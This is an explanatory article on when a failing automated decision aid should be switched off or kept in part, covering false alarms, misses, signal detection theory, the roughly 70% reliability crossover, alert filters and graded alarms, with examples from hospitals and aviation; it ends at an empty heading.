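# When an automated decision aid fails: switching it off or keeping part of it

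## How decision aids fail and what can be switched off

A decision aid is an automated system that warns, ranks or recommends while a person keeps the decision. Examples include a cockpit display that announces converging aircraft, hospital software that reminds a doctor to order a blood test, and an image reader that proposes a category for a mammogram. All of them make errors. An aid that used to be good enough can become unreliable when a software update breaks it or conditions change, or its users may notice that most of its alarms are false. Someone then has to decide whether to switch it off.

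Full disengagement means switching off the whole aid, so the person works without its output. Graded assistance means keeping only the output that is still reliable enough to use. This can be as little as go/no-go guidance, which indicates only whether to proceed. Either choice has drawbacks in false alarms, missed events and workload, and their size depends a good deal on what has gone wrong.

### Ways of failing

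The most familiar failure is an excess of false alarms, which sound when the event they warn of is absent. *A new algorithm for an old problem* (Harvey, 2023) cites estimates that 68–99% of heart-monitor alarms in hospitals are false or call for no action. Those estimates also include nuisance alerts, which are correct by the system's own rule but of no use to the person at that moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a nuisance alert at the Mayo Clinic that reminds staff to verify which medicines a patient was taking before admission. It fires when a physician opens the verification step before the pharmacist has finished with it. The medicines are still unverified at that point, so the reminder is correct by its own rule, but staff overrode 99% of about 303,000 firings over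 six months in 2023.

Sometimes a decision aid suddenly starts issuing too many reminders. After a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the reminders in the patient record fired 1,240,017 times. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that 380,835 firings would have been normal for that period. The record of one healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests.

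A miss is the opposite error, a real event for which the aid gives no alarm. Every imperfect aid with a threshold has some, scattered among its correct silences. Silent loss of output is worse, because a whole class of alarms disappears at once and nothing on the screen looks wrong. The same Boston hospital had a reminder to test thyroid function every year in patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that commonly disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients who already had the old code went on triggering the reminder, while patients who started the drug later never did. Since the rule only applies after a year on the drug, there was no visible effect at all for the first year, and then only a slow decline. By the time the fault came to light in February 2013, Wright and colleagues estimate, 9,774 firings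 had gone missing. (The number of patients is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.)

An aid can also recommend the wrong thing with no sign of doubt. People tend to go along with it. Researchers call this automation bias, which means relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the other forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a working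 AI, so the figures measure deference to supposed AI advice and cannot be applied to a clinic.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped a great deal and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no aid. Effort seems to be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The case for switching an aid off completely is probably clearest when it gives confident wrong advice, since a reader who never sees the wrong category cannot be swayed by it. But switching it off also removes the correct suggestions, which were the majority even in the mammogram experiment.

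### Counting the errors

Signal detection theory, which deals with telling real events from background noise, provides the terms for comparing these failures. Each case is a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. If an aid screens 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real, and flags 60, of which 9 are real, it produces 9 hits, 1 miss, 51 false alarms and 939 correct rejections.

| | Real event | No event | Total |
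|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 hits | 51 false alarms | 60 |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 939 correct rejections | 940 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The aid catches nine events in ten and stays silent in 95% of the cases where it should, but only 9 of its 60 alarms are real. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 15%, and a nurse or pilot who receives those alarms would call it a bad aid. Its reliability, the share of cases it classifies correctly, is 94.8%. An aid that never sounded would reach 99% on these cases, so reliability alone is a poor guide when events are rare.

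The 15% is also mostly due to the rarity of real cases. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were real and the aid worked as well as before, it would produce 90 hits and about 46 false alarms, so two alarms in three would be real. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) make the same point about air traffic control, where well over half of conflict alarms can be false.

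Behind the counts lie two properties that a designer can treat separately. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well the aid separates real events from the rest. The threshold is the level of evidence at which the alarm sounds. In the simplest model the aid gives every case a score, the scores of real events and of non-events form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

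d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that set off an alarm, here 51 in 990, or about 5.2%. With a hit rate of 90%, d′ is 1.28 + 1.63, or about 2.9.

Raising the threshold until the aid catches only 7 of the 10 events cuts false alarms from 51 to about 8, so nearly half of all alarms are real. The aid's ability to tell events from non-events, d′, stays the same. The change prevents about 43 false alarms but adds two misses, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious a miss is. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually consider a miss the more serious error and set the threshold low.

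### What errors do to the user

An alarm only works if someone responds to it, and errors change how people respond. Compliance means acting when the aid sounds an alarm, and reliance means trusting that all is well when it is silent. Many false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond late or not at all (the cry-wolf effect). Misses reduce reliance, so people start checking the raw data even when the aid is silent and have less attention for everything else.

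Choosing the threshold would be fairly simple if false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One of these aids made 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other made 32 misses and no false alarms. These students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

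After a correct alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, against 0.91 for students who had no aid. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent, even though this aid never missed a failure and its silence always meant that nothing was wrong. False alarms had damaged both compliance and reliance. The students' own d′ on the gauge was 2.04 with this aid and 3.03 without any, so switching it off would have been an improvement on this task. The groups were small, about eight students each, and the false-alarm rate was extremely high, with alarms in 32 of the 40 trials in which nothing was wrong.

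Wickens and Colcombe reached a milder conclusion about a less extreme aid. Their student pilots did a tracking task while a traffic alert, which was right about 75% of the time, warned of conflicts. In one experiment, the alert produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In the other, it produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Compliance was lower with the second setting, but accuracy and tracking performance were better. More than half of the encounters were real conflicts, though, so 42 of the 58 alarms in the second experiment were correct. False alarms seem to be tolerable when most alarms are real, but below some level of reliability, an aid leaves its users worse off than having no aid.

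### Settings between on and off

Several settings lie between full use and full disengagement, and they suit different failures.

Raising the alarm threshold is the mildest option. It helps when the aid still distinguishes events from non-events well but sounds too readily. It does little when the aid's sensitivity (d′) has fallen sharply, for example because a sensor has degraded, since each false alarm it removes then comes with more missed events.

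Another option is to silence the sound and keep the display, so that the person is interrupted less but can still look. In the experiment with evenly split errors, Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots responded to a silent red border just as fast as to a spoken warning. The border lit up the whole edge of the traffic display, close to where the pilots were already looking, so a small icon on a screen across the room may do much worse. Hospitals use alerts that don't interrupt on a large scale. Of the 51 million alert events that Al Wahsh and colleagues counted at the Mayo Clinic in six months, 92.7% were passive or never appeared on a screen.

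An aid can also rank the cases without sounding an alarm, leaving the person to decide how far down the list to go. This keeps the aid's ability to tell cases apart, which d′ measures, but removes the threshold. It makes sense if the scores have drifted upwards for everyone but the order is still right. A graded alarm, with three or more levels for how likely or serious the event is, keeps some of the ranking information and still alerts the person.

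An aid can also be restricted to the conditions in which it still works. Engineers of autonomous systems use the term "operational design domain" for the set of conditions in which they have assured that a system is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside that domain. A restricted aid might run only by day. The equivalent tools in a hospital record are more modest. The Mayo team could change the rule that triggers an alert, change how the alert appears, or limit it to certain staff, sites or services.

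A further step is to reduce the aid's detailed recommendation to a go/no-go signal. This helps when the go/no-go question is easier to answer than the detailed one, or when the signal comes from a simpler source that the fault has not affected. The benefit is easy to misjudge, because limiting the output to two answers does not by itself make the underlying judgement more accurate.

Even when an aid is fully disengaged, someone must decide whether it should keep computing its output without showing it. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes an emergency-department tool that prompts staff to consider palliative care. Before the launch, its developers ran it for four weeks with the alerts silenced and counted 844 firings in roughly 9,000 patient visits. A hospital could keep measuring a withdrawn aid in the same way, but staff would work unaided in the meantime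 and miss any event that only the aid would have caught.

### Aids that warn and aids that filter

All of this assumes that the aid produces the warnings, so switching it off stops both the false alarms and the hits. Some aids instead filter alarms from a noisy source, holding back those they classify as false before they reach the person. Switching off this kind of aid lets all the alarms through, so the person receives more false alarms.

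For example, in May 2025 hospitals in Scotland switched on an AI filter for recordings sent by heart monitors implanted under the skin. Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, followed 445 patients and counted 4,261 alerts before the change and 2,509 after it. That comparison is shaky because the paper claims twelve months of data on each side but appeared less than eleven months after the switch-on, and a shorter second period would exaggerate the fall. A better figure comes from the second period alone, when the filter held back 1,007 of 3,516 alerts. Without it, staff would have had 40% more alerts to read. At 11 to 13 minutes each, the extra alerts would have taken 185 to 218 hours a year.

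Filters for patients' vital signs reduce alarms far more. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* reports that filtering reduced the median from 137 alarms per patient per day to 19 among 716 hospital patients. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026) found a median of 74 alerts a day without a filter and 5 with one among 98 patients recovering at home. Removing measurement errors lowered the median only to 67. Nearly all of the reduction came from rules about how large a deviation had to be and how long it had to last to trigger an alert. Switching off such a filter while leaving the monitors running would probably cause operator overload, which is more alarms than the people on duty can handle in the time available.

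A filter can also cause misses by wrongly holding back alerts. Three of the patients at home had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before the event, the unfiltered system would have produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts for them, and the filtered one produced 0, 3 and 8. The patient with 0 would have deteriorated without any alert. The unfiltered counts would hardly have identified these patients either, since all three were well below the median of 74. Three cases are too few to show how many events such a filter would miss.

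For ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, the trade-off between removing false alarms and losing real ones is easier to calculate. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* describes a neural network that separates real from false alarms in a set of 5,037, of which 28.6% were real. Of the alarms it passed as real, 69.67% were real. Its overall accuracy of 83.22% and its specificity of 85.63% (the share of false alarms it correctly rejected) imply that it also rejected a little under a quarter of the real ones. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* describes a filter for implanted monitors that kept a much larger share of true episodes, 98.6%, while removing 76.0% of the false positives.

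Filters can be graded too. The one in Scotland has bypass rules that send staff any episodes the patient felt and any long spells of atrial fibrillation, however the network classifies them. The implanted-monitor filter that removed 76.0% of false positives stores the episodes it rejects, so a clinician can still find them.

### How people notice that an aid is failing

Hospitals learn of malfunctions mostly from user complaints. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospital software. Of these, 24 had learned of malfunctions from user reports, and only 6 had found any by reviewing performance reports. The sample was small and not representative, but the Boston cases show that complaints are a weak way to detect malfunctions. Users reported the flood of reminders immediately, but the missing amiodarone reminder went unnoticed for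 more than three years, until one of the investigators happened to try to demonstrate it.

Counting alarms catches some problems that complaints miss. After that discovery, the Boston team plotted the firing rate of all 201 active reminders and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped firing for 850 days, apparently because someone had edited the wrong rule. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11, which warns that a patient lacks the right isolation precautions, began firing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to its code, but the hospital had stopped requiring masks everywhere around that time.

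Machine-learning systems are especially vulnerable to such changes because the data they learned from may no longer resemble the cases they receive. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs as they arrive, before anyone has counted the errors. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, so a check on the domain's boundary would let the sign through, even though the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The detector also has its own threshold, so it produces false alarms and misses.

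Graded assistance requires someone to know which part of the aid still works. With the lead tests, the working part was clearly separate from the broken part. The reminders for children aged one, three and four continued to work normally and were worth keeping. The division was much less clear when another Boston reminder began recommending antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients who were already taking them. Users complained almost at once, but it took several weeks to trace the fault to an outside drug-classification service, which had stopped recognising any drug as an antiplatelet after a server restarted. Until then, a cautious doctor had reason to doubt every other rule that relied on drug classes, and switching off this reminder would not have removed that doubt.

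## How unreliable an aid must be before switching it off is better

The best-known estimate is that an aid has to be right in about 70% of cases to do more good than harm. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reached it in 2007 by pooling experiments that compared people working with an imperfect aid against people working without one. Later tests broadly agree, but the number is much less exact than it looks, and a standard piece of theory implies that there should be no such threshold.

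### Where the 70% comes from

Wickens and Dixon calculated how far people's performance with each aid was above or below their performance without it, then fitted a straight line relating that difference to the aid's reliability. The line rises with reliability and crosses zero at 0.70. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, counts 35 data points from 20 studies and reports that reliability explained 41% of the variance. The remaining 59% came from other sources, such as the task, the kind of error or chance.

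The choice of studies limits where the 70% threshold applies. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon only accepted experiments in which the user could see all the raw data and the aid had no information that the user lacked. A smoke detector in an empty room doesn't meet those conditions, and it can be worth keeping at a much lower reliability because switching it off leaves the room unmonitored. Users in the experiments also had to know that the aid made errors. When an aid has just begun to fail and nobody knows, the threshold should probably be higher than 70%, because users who still trust the aid have no reason to check it.

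Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis because the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close, was accurate enough to show on the main radar display. Controllers generally thought it produced too many false or nuisance alerts. Their stricter meta-analysis of 12 studies put the crossover at a reliability of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72. An aid above 0.72 will probably help, but at 0.60 the data don't show whether an aid helps or harms.

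They also looked for a crossover in the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the positive predictive value, but found no reliable relationship between any of these and the benefit. That is unfortunate, because reliability depends heavily on how someone counts non-events. Rein and colleagues calculated Conflict Probe's reliability in two ways from the same alerts. It was above 0.72 when they included a large set of aircraft pairs that the tool had correctly not flagged, and below 0.39 when they gave it no credit for these non-events. A laboratory task avoids this problem because it has a fixed number of trials, but anyone who applies the 70% rule to a real alarm has to decide which non-events to count.

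Results from single experiments are mixed near the crossover. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60% aid did not. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, a 60% reliable aid whose only errors were false alarms clearly harmed performance. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* reports a test of alarms whose errors were mostly missed events, at four levels of reliability from 68.75% to 93.75%. All four groups did better at the monitoring task than a group without alarms. But the group with the least reliable alarm needed more attentional effort to do so, and did relatively worse on the task they were doing at the same time. Measuring only the monitoring would have missed these drawbacks.

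### The same aid in quiet and busy periods

Workload can determine whether an imperfect aid is better than no aid. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search the ground for targets and watch gauges for system failures. One group had no aid for the gauges, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. Over ten system failures, one of these two aids made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. Some failures occurred while the pilot was simply flying, and others while the pilot was inspecting a target.

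| | No aid | Perfect aid | 60% aid, mostly false alarms | 60% aid, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Even the poor aids more than halved the response time in quiet periods, but pilots would have been far better off without them in busy periods. The groups had only about ten pilots each, so the percentages are rough, but the drop from 92% to 42% is too large to be explained by the small group size.

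Eye tracking suggests that the false alarms did harm by slowing pilots' responses. Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds with the perfect aid. They then spent an estimated 7.5 seconds more checking whether the alert was real. Pilots had only 30 seconds to catch a failure before it counted as missed, so a delay of this size could easily use up the time. With a ten-minute deadline, the same delay might have mattered very little. The drawback of the miss-prone aid was that its users watched the gauges more in quiet periods, spending 18.6% of their looking time on them, compared with 13.0% for pilots with no aid.

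The 60% label is also somewhat questionable. It seems to come from counting four errors against ten failures, ignoring the time when the aid was correctly silent. If that time were included, both aids would have scored well above 70%, and they still did harm.

How easily users can check an alarm also matters. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. When few alarms were real and participants could not check them, they ignored a large share. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort. A more demanding second task made them ignore alarms again. Users can therefore best tolerate a poor aid when they have time to check its alarms, although they also need the aid least then.

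### Why an ideal user would keep almost any aid

Signal detection theory points the other way. Suppose a person and an aid judge the same case on independent evidence, and the person gives each source exactly the weight it deserves. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, by Meyer and Kuchar (2020), gives the sensitivity of the pair as

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

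The square of the aid's d′ can't be negative, so the team is never worse than the person alone. An aid with no information adds nothing, and the ideal user ignores it. Any aid that does better than chance helps a little.

The formula uses d′, so reliability must first be converted. If real events and non-events are equally common and the threshold is not biased towards either, d′ is twice the z-value of the reliability. Wickens and Colcombe equate a reliability of 75% with a d′ of 1.35 in this way, and 70% corresponds to about 1.05. A person with a d′ of 2 is correct in about 84% of cases. Adding the 70% aid gives the team a d′ of √(4 + 1.10), or about 2.26, which corresponds to 87% correct. Adding a 60% aid instead gives about 85%, still slightly above the person alone.

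The gain depends on how accurate the person is alone. Someone with a d′ of 1 is correct in 69% of cases alone, and the same 70% aid would raise that to about 77%. Meyer and Kuchar find that the pair gains most when the person and the aid are about equally good. If one is much better than the other, the weaker one adds little. For a skilled user, a 70% aid adds at most three correct cases in a hundred, so a small mistake in using it is enough to lose the benefit.

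This best case is usually unattainable in practice. The formula assumes that the aid passes on all its evidence, but a plain alarm gives only a yes or no (graded alarms keep more of the information). When a person and an aid both have a d′ of 1, the formula gives 1.41, but Meyer and Kuchar calculate that the best possible result with a yes/no aid is about 1.3. For the person with a d′ of 2 in the example, a yes/no aid raises 84% to about 86%. The formula also assumes that the person and the aid err independently. If the same blurred image makes both more likely to err, the aid helps less.

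### How real users lose the gain

Real users, unlike the ideal user, have to guess how much weight the aid deserves. In the example of the skilled person and the 70% yes/no aid, the person is correct 84% of the time alone and 86% of the time when giving the aid the right weight. Doubling that weight lowers accuracy to about 85%, and tripling it lowers accuracy to 81%, which is worse than using no aid. Too little weight does much less harm with an aid like this, because accuracy only falls back towards 84%.

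People tend to rely too much on bad aids. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which participants gave good aids too little weight but kept responding to warnings that had no relation to the true state of the system. Bartlett and McCarley found a related pattern. Their participants made nearly the best possible use of the 60% aid, which was to mostly ignore it, but fell furthest short with the better aids, which there would be little reason to switch off. Wickens and Colcombe were less optimistic about poor aids, and suggested that below about 75% reliability people may keep depending on an aid that they would do better to ignore.

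Even a user who isn't misled by bad advice can lose by spending time on it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, show this with a short calculation. An aid is right 70% of the time, and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice, accepts half of it and rejects the other half, with no ability to tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice the person has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The share of correct answers is then

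0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

The person now does worse with the aid than either would alone. The whole loss comes from the time spent rejecting advice. If rejecting advice took no time, so that the person was still right in 60% of cases afterwards, overall accuracy would be 65% and the aid would be worth having.

The example also shows that there can't be one crossover for every user, because more careful users, who reject more of the advice, need a more accurate aid to break even. With these numbers, the aid must be right 80% of the time for a person who accepts half of its advice, 70% for one who accepts two thirds, and 60% for one who accepts all of it.

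One objection is that people don't reject advice at random. Lehner and colleagues reply that a less accurate problem solver shouldn't be expected to spot the errors of a more accurate one before doing any independent work, because a person who could do that easily wouldn't need the aid. They also calculate what happens if the user has some skill at spotting errors. A user who accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice gets 66% right, which is better than working alone but worse than accepting everything. With an aid that is right only 55% of the time, and so is less accurate than the person, a user who accepts 90% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice gets 68% right, which is better than either could do alone. Knowing when an aid is wrong can therefore matter more than how often it is wrong, which is a strong argument for graded assistance wherever the failing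 part is easy to recognise. However, a user who accepts 90% of the correct advice and only 10% of the wrong advice is extremely perceptive.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust sensibly to an aid's reliability, at least on average. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which participants did two tasks at once and could follow, ignore or check an aid. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were real, the percentage people followed without checking rose by about seven points. People mostly followed alarms without checking when more than about 70% were real, and mostly checked them when fewer were. When the aid was silent, they mostly relied on it without checking if its silence was correct more than about 60% of the time. Schuler notes that 70% is close to Wickens and Dixon's crossover and infers that people check when they should. The match may well be a coincidence, because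 Wickens and Dixon measured how overall reliability affects performance, whereas Schuler measured how the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real) affects behaviour. The data on checking alarms also come from only three articles. In addition, people who face too many alarms don't have time to check them.

### One shift, worked through

In a hypothetical 480-minute shift, an operator needs two minutes to check each alarm, which allows 240 checks. The raw system produces 300 alarms, of which 10 are real, so the operator doesn't have time to check them all. An aid sorts these alarms, but it has begun to fail.

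With the aid off, the operator checks 240 of the 300 alarms in no particular order and finds 8 of the 10 real ones on average. The degraded aid flags 150 alarms, including 7 of the real ones. An operator who checks only the flagged alarms finds those 7 in 300 minutes, which is 180 minutes less than with the aid off. Switching the aid off is better unless the time saved is worth more than finding one more real alarm.

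The operator can also use the same output only to decide what to check first. The first 150 checks cover the flagged alarms and find 7 real events. The remaining 90 checks cover 60% of the unflagged alarms, which contain the other 3 events, and find 1.8 more, for a total of 8.8. If the aid gets worse and its 150 flagged alarms contain only 4 real events, the same method finds those 4 plus 60% of the other 6, for a total of 7.6, and the operator should switch the aid off.

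| | Alarms checked | Real events found if 7 are flagged | Real events found if 4 are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid off | 240 | 8 | 8 |
| Aid as a filter | 150 | 7 | 4 |
| Aid sets the order | 240 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

Using the aid to order the alarms breaks even with having no aid when 5 of the 150 alarms it flags are real events, the number it would catch by flagging half of the alarms at random. A random order does no harm because the operator would have had to pick some order anyway, so the aid does harm only if its order is worse than chance. Using the aid as a filter breaks even only when 8 of the 150 are real events.

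In the case with 7 real events flagged, the aid classifies 154 of the 300 alarms correctly, a reliability of 51%. Under the 70% rule it should be switched off, and that is right if it is used as a filter. But when it is used only to order the work, it still helps find nearly one more event per shift. The rule comes from experiments in which an aid's errors interrupted or misled people, and an aid that only sets the order of work they must do anyway interrupts and misleads them less.

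The example assumes that every check gives the right answer and that a real event can wait until the operator reaches it. It also assumes that the operator is just as careful with the last 90 alarms as with the first 150, which is doubtful if the aid has effectively labelled those 90 unimportant. The result also depends on there being more alarms than the operator can check. With 200 raw alarms instead of 300, the operator could check them all without the aid and miss nothing, so a filter could only lose events.

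### The person who has to take over

All these comparisons assume that someone who loses the aid will perform at the unaided baseline. In experiments, that baseline often comes from people who never had the aid. Someone who has come to depend on an aid may perform below that baseline after losing it.

Pooled results from 18 experiments support this. The experiments compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work the system takes over, from gathering and interpreting information to choosing and carrying out an action. The pooled measure is a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse. The average was +0.51 while the system worked and −0.34, over nine experiments, when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. More automation also went with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29), although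 that result varied a good deal between experiments.

The trade-off was steepest where the system went from interpreting information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlations were +0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, so its exact size means little. A plausible explanation for the steeper trade-off is that people who still choose the action themselves have to keep track of what is going on. A decision aid that only warns leaves the choice to them, while one that recommends a specific action takes over part of it. Withdrawing the recommendations early and keeping the warnings might therefore keep people in better practice for when the warnings fail too.

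The less accurate people are without an aid, the less reliable it must be to justify keeping it. Lehner's user, who accepts two thirds of the advice and would be right 60% of the time after losing the aid, needs an aid that is right 70% of the time. If that user would be right only 55% of the time without it, an aid that is right 62.5% of the time is good enough to keep.

The breakdown results probably overstate the harm of a deliberate switch-off, because the failures came as a surprise. A hospital or airline that plans to switch off an aid can announce it, add staff and let people practise first. None of the 18 experiments gave participants that practice. On the other hand, the participants in all but four of them were students, who had no long-established skill to lose. Endoscopists' results without AI after a period of working with it are a more direct test of skill loss.

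### Whether users notice a slow decline

A threshold is only useful if someone knows whether the aid is above or below it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an aid's reliability has to drop before its users report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time. After a training phase, the aid's reliability stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points without warning. Participants checked its individual outputs over 100 trials and pressed a button as soon as they thought it had become less reliable overall.

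The researchers then estimated how large a drop would lead half of the participants to press the button within a given number of trials.

| Trials seen | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 trials are extrapolations, because no aid in the experiment lost more than ten points. By 100 trials participants appear to detect declines very well, especially in the aid that started at 75%, but some of this apparent skill is just readiness to press the button. Many of them also reported failures that hadn't happened. Under the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% aid within 100 trials when nothing had changed, against about 9% for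 the 90% aid. A hospital that acted on such reports would sometimes switch off an aid that was working as well as before.

A ten-point drop in reliability does more harm when the aid is less reliable to begin with. The aid that drops from 90% to 80% stays above the 70% crossover, so slow detection does limited harm. The other drops from 75% to 65%, which is below the crossover, and half of the participants still hadn't reported a problem after about 40 trials. In experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, which Schuler summarises, participants classifying vessels in a maritime simulation were also slow to adjust. They changed how often they accepted the aid's advice as its reliability changed, but they started out using it too little.

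Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Even someone who kept a perfect tally of 40 verdicts from an aid that is right 75% of the time would know its reliability only to within about 13 points either way, so they could easily miss a real drop of ten points. Tan's participants also had unusually good conditions, since they knew a decline was possible and could check the aid's outputs as they went. On a ward where staff learn the true answer in one case a week, it would take them about nine months to check 40 cases.

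## Whether graded alarms work better than on/off alarms

An on/off alarm sounds the same for a near-certain emergency as for a borderline reading. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed an alarm that shows how likely the event is, which researchers now call a likelihood alarm. It uses the same detector as an on/off alarm, with the same sensitivity (d′), but adds at least one threshold. In a three-level version, weak evidence triggers a yellow warning and strong evidence triggers a red alarm. Other graded alarms, such as collision warnings in cars, show how urgent a developing problem is.

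Sorkin and his co-authors had people do a tracking task while an alarm helped them with a second task. The graded version, called a likelihood alarm, had four levels, from no signal to an urgent alarm. According to Wickens and Colcombe, it did not affect tracking, but it improved performance on the second task when tracking was difficult. The result is promising but preliminary, because only four people took part.

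Later results on graded alarms are mixed. The question matters for a failing aid because a detector too unreliable for an on/off alarm might still be worth keeping if it gave graded alarms instead.

### The Berlin experiments

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have run a series of closely matched tests in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which meant subtracting one three-digit number from another, and decided whether to repair containers of the finished product. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points each time they repaired a good container or let a faulty one pass.

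*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarms for flagging faulty containers. Each of the 44 students in the study used one of them. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The on/off alarm flagged 68 containers, and 43% of its alarms were real. The three-level alarm flagged the same number but split them into 16 red alarms (88% real) and 52 yellow warnings (29% real). The four-level alarm split the warnings again, into 18 amber ones (50% real) and 34 yellow ones (18% real). The students knew these percentages before the main test but could not inspect the containers themselves.

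Students with the on/off alarm made a repair after 38 of the 68 alarms. Those with the three-level alarm responded to all 16 red alarms but only 12 of the 52 warnings. Those with the four-level alarm responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. Both graded groups made significantly fewer wrong decisions than the on/off group, and the four-level group made the fewest.

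The response counts show roughly where the gain came from. Within a level, the students had no means of telling real alerts from false ones, so their responses should have been correct about as often as the level itself. On that assumption, the errors per 100 containers were approximately these:

| Alarm | Needless repairs | Faulty containers missed |
|---|---|---|
| On/off | 22 | 14 |
| Three levels | 11 | 13 |
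| Four levels | 9 | 10 |

Most of the improvement was in needless repairs, which fell significantly, whereas misses did not fall significantly. The three groups did equally well at the other task, ordering chemicals, so the levels had no measurable effect on it.

A student who ignored the on/off alarm and never repaired anything would have made 30 errors by missing every faulty container, fewer than the roughly 36 errors the on/off group made. By the experiment's scoring, that group would have been better off with the alarm switched off, while both graded groups were better off with theirs, even though all three alarms had the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.7). But if missing a faulty container were at least 1.4 times as bad as a needless repair, as it probably would be in most real plants, the on/off alarm would be worth keeping too.

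### Acting on red and checking yellow

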